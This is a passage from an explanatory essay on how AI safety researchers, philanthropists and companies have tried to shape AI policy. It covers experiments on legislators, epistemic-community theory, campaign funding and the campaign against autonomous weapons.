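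Officials may also cite experts to support something they already wanted to do. In China, supporters of AI safety work won a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which plays a role similar to that of other countries' institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this a significant victory for a group that had long warned of catastrophic risks, but also thinks the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. Both can be true, because a government that wants to join international meetings needs people to represent it, and the scientists it sends may gain a platform without having persuaded anyone that machines could escape control.

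### What each method can establish

Researchers have four main ways to study influence:

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a decision step by step | Whether an idea reached the people drafting a policy, and when | Rarely shows what they would have done without it |
| Comparing texts | Whether documents share wording or priorities | Both may have copied a third |
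| Field experiments | Whether a message or briefing changed what officials did | Nobody can randomly assign a summit or a statute |
| Interviews | How insiders think a decision came about | People forget, and may exaggerate their own part |

California's SB 53 is a good case for tracing expert influence step by step, because the expert group's phrase about circumventing oversight appears in a committee's analysis and in the statute. The evidence of influence would be stronger if drafts written before the group's report lacked the phrase. Even then, researchers could not tell from the record whether Governor Newsom would have signed a similar bill without the report.

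Comparing texts works best when researchers look at priorities as well as vocabulary. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the US federal agenda on AI by the political scientist Daniel Schiff, found that advocates of AI ethics had been remarkably successful at getting policymakers to discuss social and ethical questions. But the success was partial, which counting the word "ethics" would not have shown. Policymakers had added those concerns to a traditional strategy built around economic and geopolitical goals.

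Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, faced the same problem with a roadmap from a bipartisan group of senators. Frazier read its section on guarding against AI risks as a sign of the safety community's political relevance, but politicians give up fairly little by including such a section, and the headlines were about the roadmap's focus on innovation.

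### Experiments on legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on advising lawmakers about AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some messages gave expert information with a fact sheet, some told a story, and the control messages only described the think tank. The messages also differed in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics.

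All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register, or attended. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective because the difference is so small. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control message (an invented figure), about 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the stories.

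The subject of the story mattered little. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes one story about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, and so did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

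This is strong evidence that a well-written email can get a legislator's attention, but a legislator who clicks may not vote any differently. None of the stories the researchers describe was about machines resisting control, and legislators received far fewer emails about AI in 2021 than they do now. Still, the result fits the response to Russell's testimony. The passage that politicians in both Washington and London repeated was his joke about answering an alien civilisation with an out-of-office reply.

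*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), an earlier experiment closer to lawmaking, tested how staff briefings affect legislators' positions. Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in an unnamed southern state. He told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, in an interview that he had met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 real bills, choosing at random which legislators to brief on which bills. Briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor a bill. They also affected legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed, according to the center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

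Christian Fong's research on Congress, described in the same episode, found that when members joined a new committee in the middle of a term, their usual cosponsors began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. Persuading one well-placed legislator may therefore do more than emailing a hundred. But AI safety advocates have had two such allies in the Senate, Blumenthal and Hawley, since 2023, and Congress has not passed the senators' bill.

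Zelizer's briefings came from inside the legislature, and presumably few of the 16 bills threatened an industry worth trillions of dollars. Advice probably has the most effect when a legislator has no firm view and nobody powerful objects. AI policy fit those conditions much better in most statehouses in 2021 than it does in Washington in 2026.

### Researchers as an epistemic community

Political scientists call groups like the one around Russell *epistemic communities*, meaning networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about how something works, agree on what counts as good evidence, and want the same kind of policy. The standard example is the scientists and strategists who shaped thinking about nuclear weapons before the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

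The political scientist Mai'a Cross reviewed research on these communities in 2013 and identified five conditions that make them more persuasive:

1. The issue is uncertain, and politicians care about it.
2. The experts can reach decision-makers and understand what they want.
3. The field has what she calls coherence: respected numerical data, a subject that involves technical systems, and goals that fit the norms of existing institutions.
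4. The experts get involved early, or in a technical phase of policymaking.
5. They are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals.

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied the list to AI researchers' campaigns between 2013 and 2019 and concluded that all five conditions broadly favoured the researchers. He expected their opportunity for influence to shrink, but not disappear, as the issue became more familiar and more political. Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he was writing about a community he belonged to. He also chose examples of activism without comparing them with similar campaigns that failed, so his paper offers possible reasons for the researchers' success but cannot test them.

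Six years later, some of the conditions have improved and others have become worse.

AI matters far more to politicians than it did in 2020. Belfield thought the sense of crisis might fade, but ChatGPT and then the Hugging Face break-in strengthened it. Experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is.

Researchers can also reach more senior people. Bengio co-chairs a UN panel and Russell has testified to the Senate. But access helps less when the listener already has an opinion. Leicht argues that in 2023 politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and welcomed a neutral briefing, which gave advocates some freedom to recommend a policy along with it. By 2025 many politicians thought they understood the subject, sometimes wrongly, and treated the same experts as one lobby among many.

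The evidence on coherence is mixed. Government institutes now produce many measurements of what models can do, which hardly existed in 2020. However, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with so small a sample the true share citing such checks could be as high as about 28%. Even that would be low for a field whose findings may justify stopping a product's release. Nine of the ten papers did discuss remaining risks or uncertainties.

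Coherence also depends on what the experts ask for. Almost any safety regulator is used to testing products before they go on sale, but not to prohibiting a technology that governments hope will make their countries rich.

The timing has become less favourable for expert advocacy, as Belfield predicted. His best example came from an early, technical phase, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, when Commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that the law would build on the 2019 guidelines from the Commission's expert group. American AI policymaking looked bipartisan at first, but *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how partisan triggers began to divide it. Leicht observes that anyone can now find out in seconds which side an expert took on SB 1047, and that this is enough to discredit the expert with some legislators.

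Technical phases still occur. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the European code of practice in 2024 and 2025, and the code describes loss of control in far more detail than anything Congress has passed. This fits Cross's theory, but one would also expect it simply because the EU had already adopted a law that needed a code.

Unity is probably the researchers' weakest point. Li and Russell publicly disagreed about SB 1047, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer a rival account of control that appeals to governments reluctant to regulate. The researchers' opponents in industry are also divided. Amodei and Altman have called for a slower pace, while the heads of Meta and Nvidia resist one. Cross's condition is that a group be more united than its competitors, and it is hard to say which side is more united.

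### How the community sustains itself

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community behind much of this advocacy by looking at four places where it forms and produces knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, find the forums, take career advice from the same network, and end up working at an AI company while reading the network's research.

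Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which Ahmed and colleagues think guarantees the community a continuing say in debates about AI. Their study explains well how the same ideas can reach a minister from several sources, but it does not measure whether the minister acts differently as a result.

Agreement among people who learned about the danger from the same forums is weaker evidence than it seems, as is agreement among expert reports that share authors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. This criticism applies less to Russell and Bengio, who made their reputations in universities long before the community existed.

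A belief is not wrong just because the people who hold it learned from one another, as most climate scientists did. But Navaie's small result matters because politicians deciding how far to trust a consensus need to know how much checking it has passed.

### What governments were willing to adopt

By 2025 the safety community had two visible successes, a growing number of national institutes and a regular series of summits. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, report an explanation that came out of a workshop in Britain. Public fascination with human extinction may have helped to attract attention, but they attribute the community's success mainly to giving policymakers the kind of advice they like:

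- numbers, such as scores on tests of dangerous capabilities;
- specific actions, such as requiring *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave;
- additions to existing rules, instead of sweeping new laws.

The workshop had 13 participants: five senior university researchers, four people from regulators, and four from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. They met to discuss chatbots that form relationships with their users, and looked to AI safety for lessons. Pi and colleagues say their analysis is a synthesis and does not directly represent the group's consensus. It is an informed opinion about why AI safety advocacy worked, from people who were mostly observers of it.

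Their explanation fits what happened to Russell's proposals in Washington, where testing survived but compulsory withdrawal did not. But measures of this kind are easier for a government to agree to because they constrain nobody very much. If advocates succeed by asking for less, their success is poor evidence that they have changed anyone's mind.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) instead attributes the summits' success to a purpose that other international bodies did not serve, a regular schedule, and early hosts who knew a lot about AI safety. These factors better explain why the summits continued than why the first one happened.

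Late in 2024, Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* argued that the political opening after ChatGPT had been too small for what advocates wanted to achieve. California's SB 1047 had failed, and President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger. That assessment was partly premature. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU's duties on the most capable models took effect that August, and California passed SB 53 in September.

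Leicht's explanation for the decline has held up better. He argued that voters cared more about other issues, that neither American party had adopted the cause, and that strict rules cost too much for Congress to pass quietly. He added that a serious accident could change this, but that nobody should plan on one. Senators from both parties began negotiating over new rules in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers' arguments had hardly changed in the meantime, which suggests that the break-in influenced the senators more than the advocacy did. But the senators may have understood what the break-in meant because of years of advocacy.

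### Money for advice

Philanthropists have paid for much of the advocacy. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the movement through his foundation's Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk, says the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million in 2024. The gift, in cryptocurrency from the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, dates from 2021, and 2024 seems to be the year of the press report. The paper objects that concern on this scale needs an equally strong argument.

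The most disputed spending is on people who work inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was financing AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network steered legislators towards speculative dangers and away from present ones, and that proposals such as licensing could benefit leading AI companies with ties to the funders.

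Washington has long had fellowships of this kind. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers at NASA, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 through an American Association for the Advancement of Science programme (Wagstaff 2026). Congress has few technical staff, and an office without a fellow would probably get more of its information from lobbyists. In a 2019 survey, Missouri's legislators said they relied mainly on colleagues, lobbyists and cursory web searches for information (*How Missouri's Legislators Got Their "Science Notes"*, Issues in Science and Technology).

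This is a good defence of fellowships, but a weaker defence of funding them from a single source with a strong view. A scientific society that sends experts in many fields has less of an agenda than a foundation that thinks AI may end the world. Missouri's organisers, who worried about partisanship, reduced the problem by keeping their fellows out of legislators' own offices and having them supply evidence to any lawmaker who wanted it.

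Nobody has published a test of whether Horizon's fellows changed a bill. Zelizer's experiment makes such an effect plausible, because fellows in effect brief the offices they work in continuously. His result would apply equally to fellows with a different funder.

### Money from companies

Companies can buy access more directly. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation revealed this only to a randomly chosen group of offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to be available when they knew that donors were coming. As with the emails about AI, the experiment measured attention, not votes.

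Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts in 2024 about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its private interest. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems and measurements officials consider. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and similar advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information about their own products. These figures show which tactics worried the interviewees, not how often each one works.

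Academic influence matters most to the argument about experts, because a company that chooses which research to fund or which professors to promote can affect advice that legislators later see as independent.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached the harsher conclusion that the companies' influence is a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers analysed news articles about large international AI events and found 27 known patterns of corporate capture, similar to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. Reporters are more likely to notice executives' public appearances than lawyers' changes to the wording of rules, and evidence that companies used a tactic does not show that it worked.

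Since 2025 the companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

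Because of the Anthropic donation, some of the money for regulation comes from a company that the regulation would cover. The dispute is therefore not simply between rich companies that oppose rules and poor experts who want them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies an old idea from economics that could explain such support. The idea comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they profited. In the institute's version, sincere advocates persuade legislators that a technology is dangerous, and established companies then shape the resulting rules to burden their competitors.

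The theory is plausible, but it predicts that large companies will generally welcome regulation, and the backers of Leading the Future are spending heavily to prevent it. A fund that attacks one legislator as a warning may also influence many others it never attacks or gives money to, and experiments on access would not detect that effect.

### Autonomous weapons, a longer campaign

AI researchers began a separate campaign, against weapons that select and kill targets without human control, a decade before ChatGPT became widely known. The campaign meets most of Cross's conditions, and its request for a treaty was unusually clear.

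The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in early 2013. By the end of that year, states had agreed to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricted landmines and banned blinding lasers. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, including Russell, have signed an open letter from July 2015. Russell also appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which small drones hunt people down, and he and three colleagues defended it in print. Other researchers briefed diplomats in private.

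Belfield credits the researchers with putting autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda. In 2020 he thought the campaign against them had prospects similar to those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at a similar stage. However, those earlier campaigns each produced a treaty within about five years, and the campaign against autonomous weapons was already seven years old by 2020.

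In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only three, including Russia, voted against it. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. But members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement that nearly all the others want. Their expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to finish work on the elements of a possible agreement, and any new protocol would also need consensus.

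The campaigners could leave this forum, as the opponents of landmines did, and write a treaty with the states willing to join. The landmine treaty did a lot of good without the United States, Russia or China. But without those three countries, a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover few of the countries best able to build such weapons, and a treaty on superintelligence would cover almost none of the companies trying to build it.

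Belfield mentions that the two causes also share the obstacle of having no victims to count. Opponents of landmines could show diplomats how many people the mines had maimed, but opponents of weapons that armies had not yet used had no such figure. People who warn about losing control of AI have none either, and in the worst case, the first reliable figure would come too late to prevent the harm.

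Researchers got quicker results when they pressured employers and universities. In April 2018 about 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. The same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Department of Defense. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract.

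Belfield attributes this to the shortage of skilled people. A company that cannot easily replace its researchers has to listen to them. In one small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might be harmful, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI had the same kind of power. That power may not last. Amodei says AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and a company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to fear losing them.
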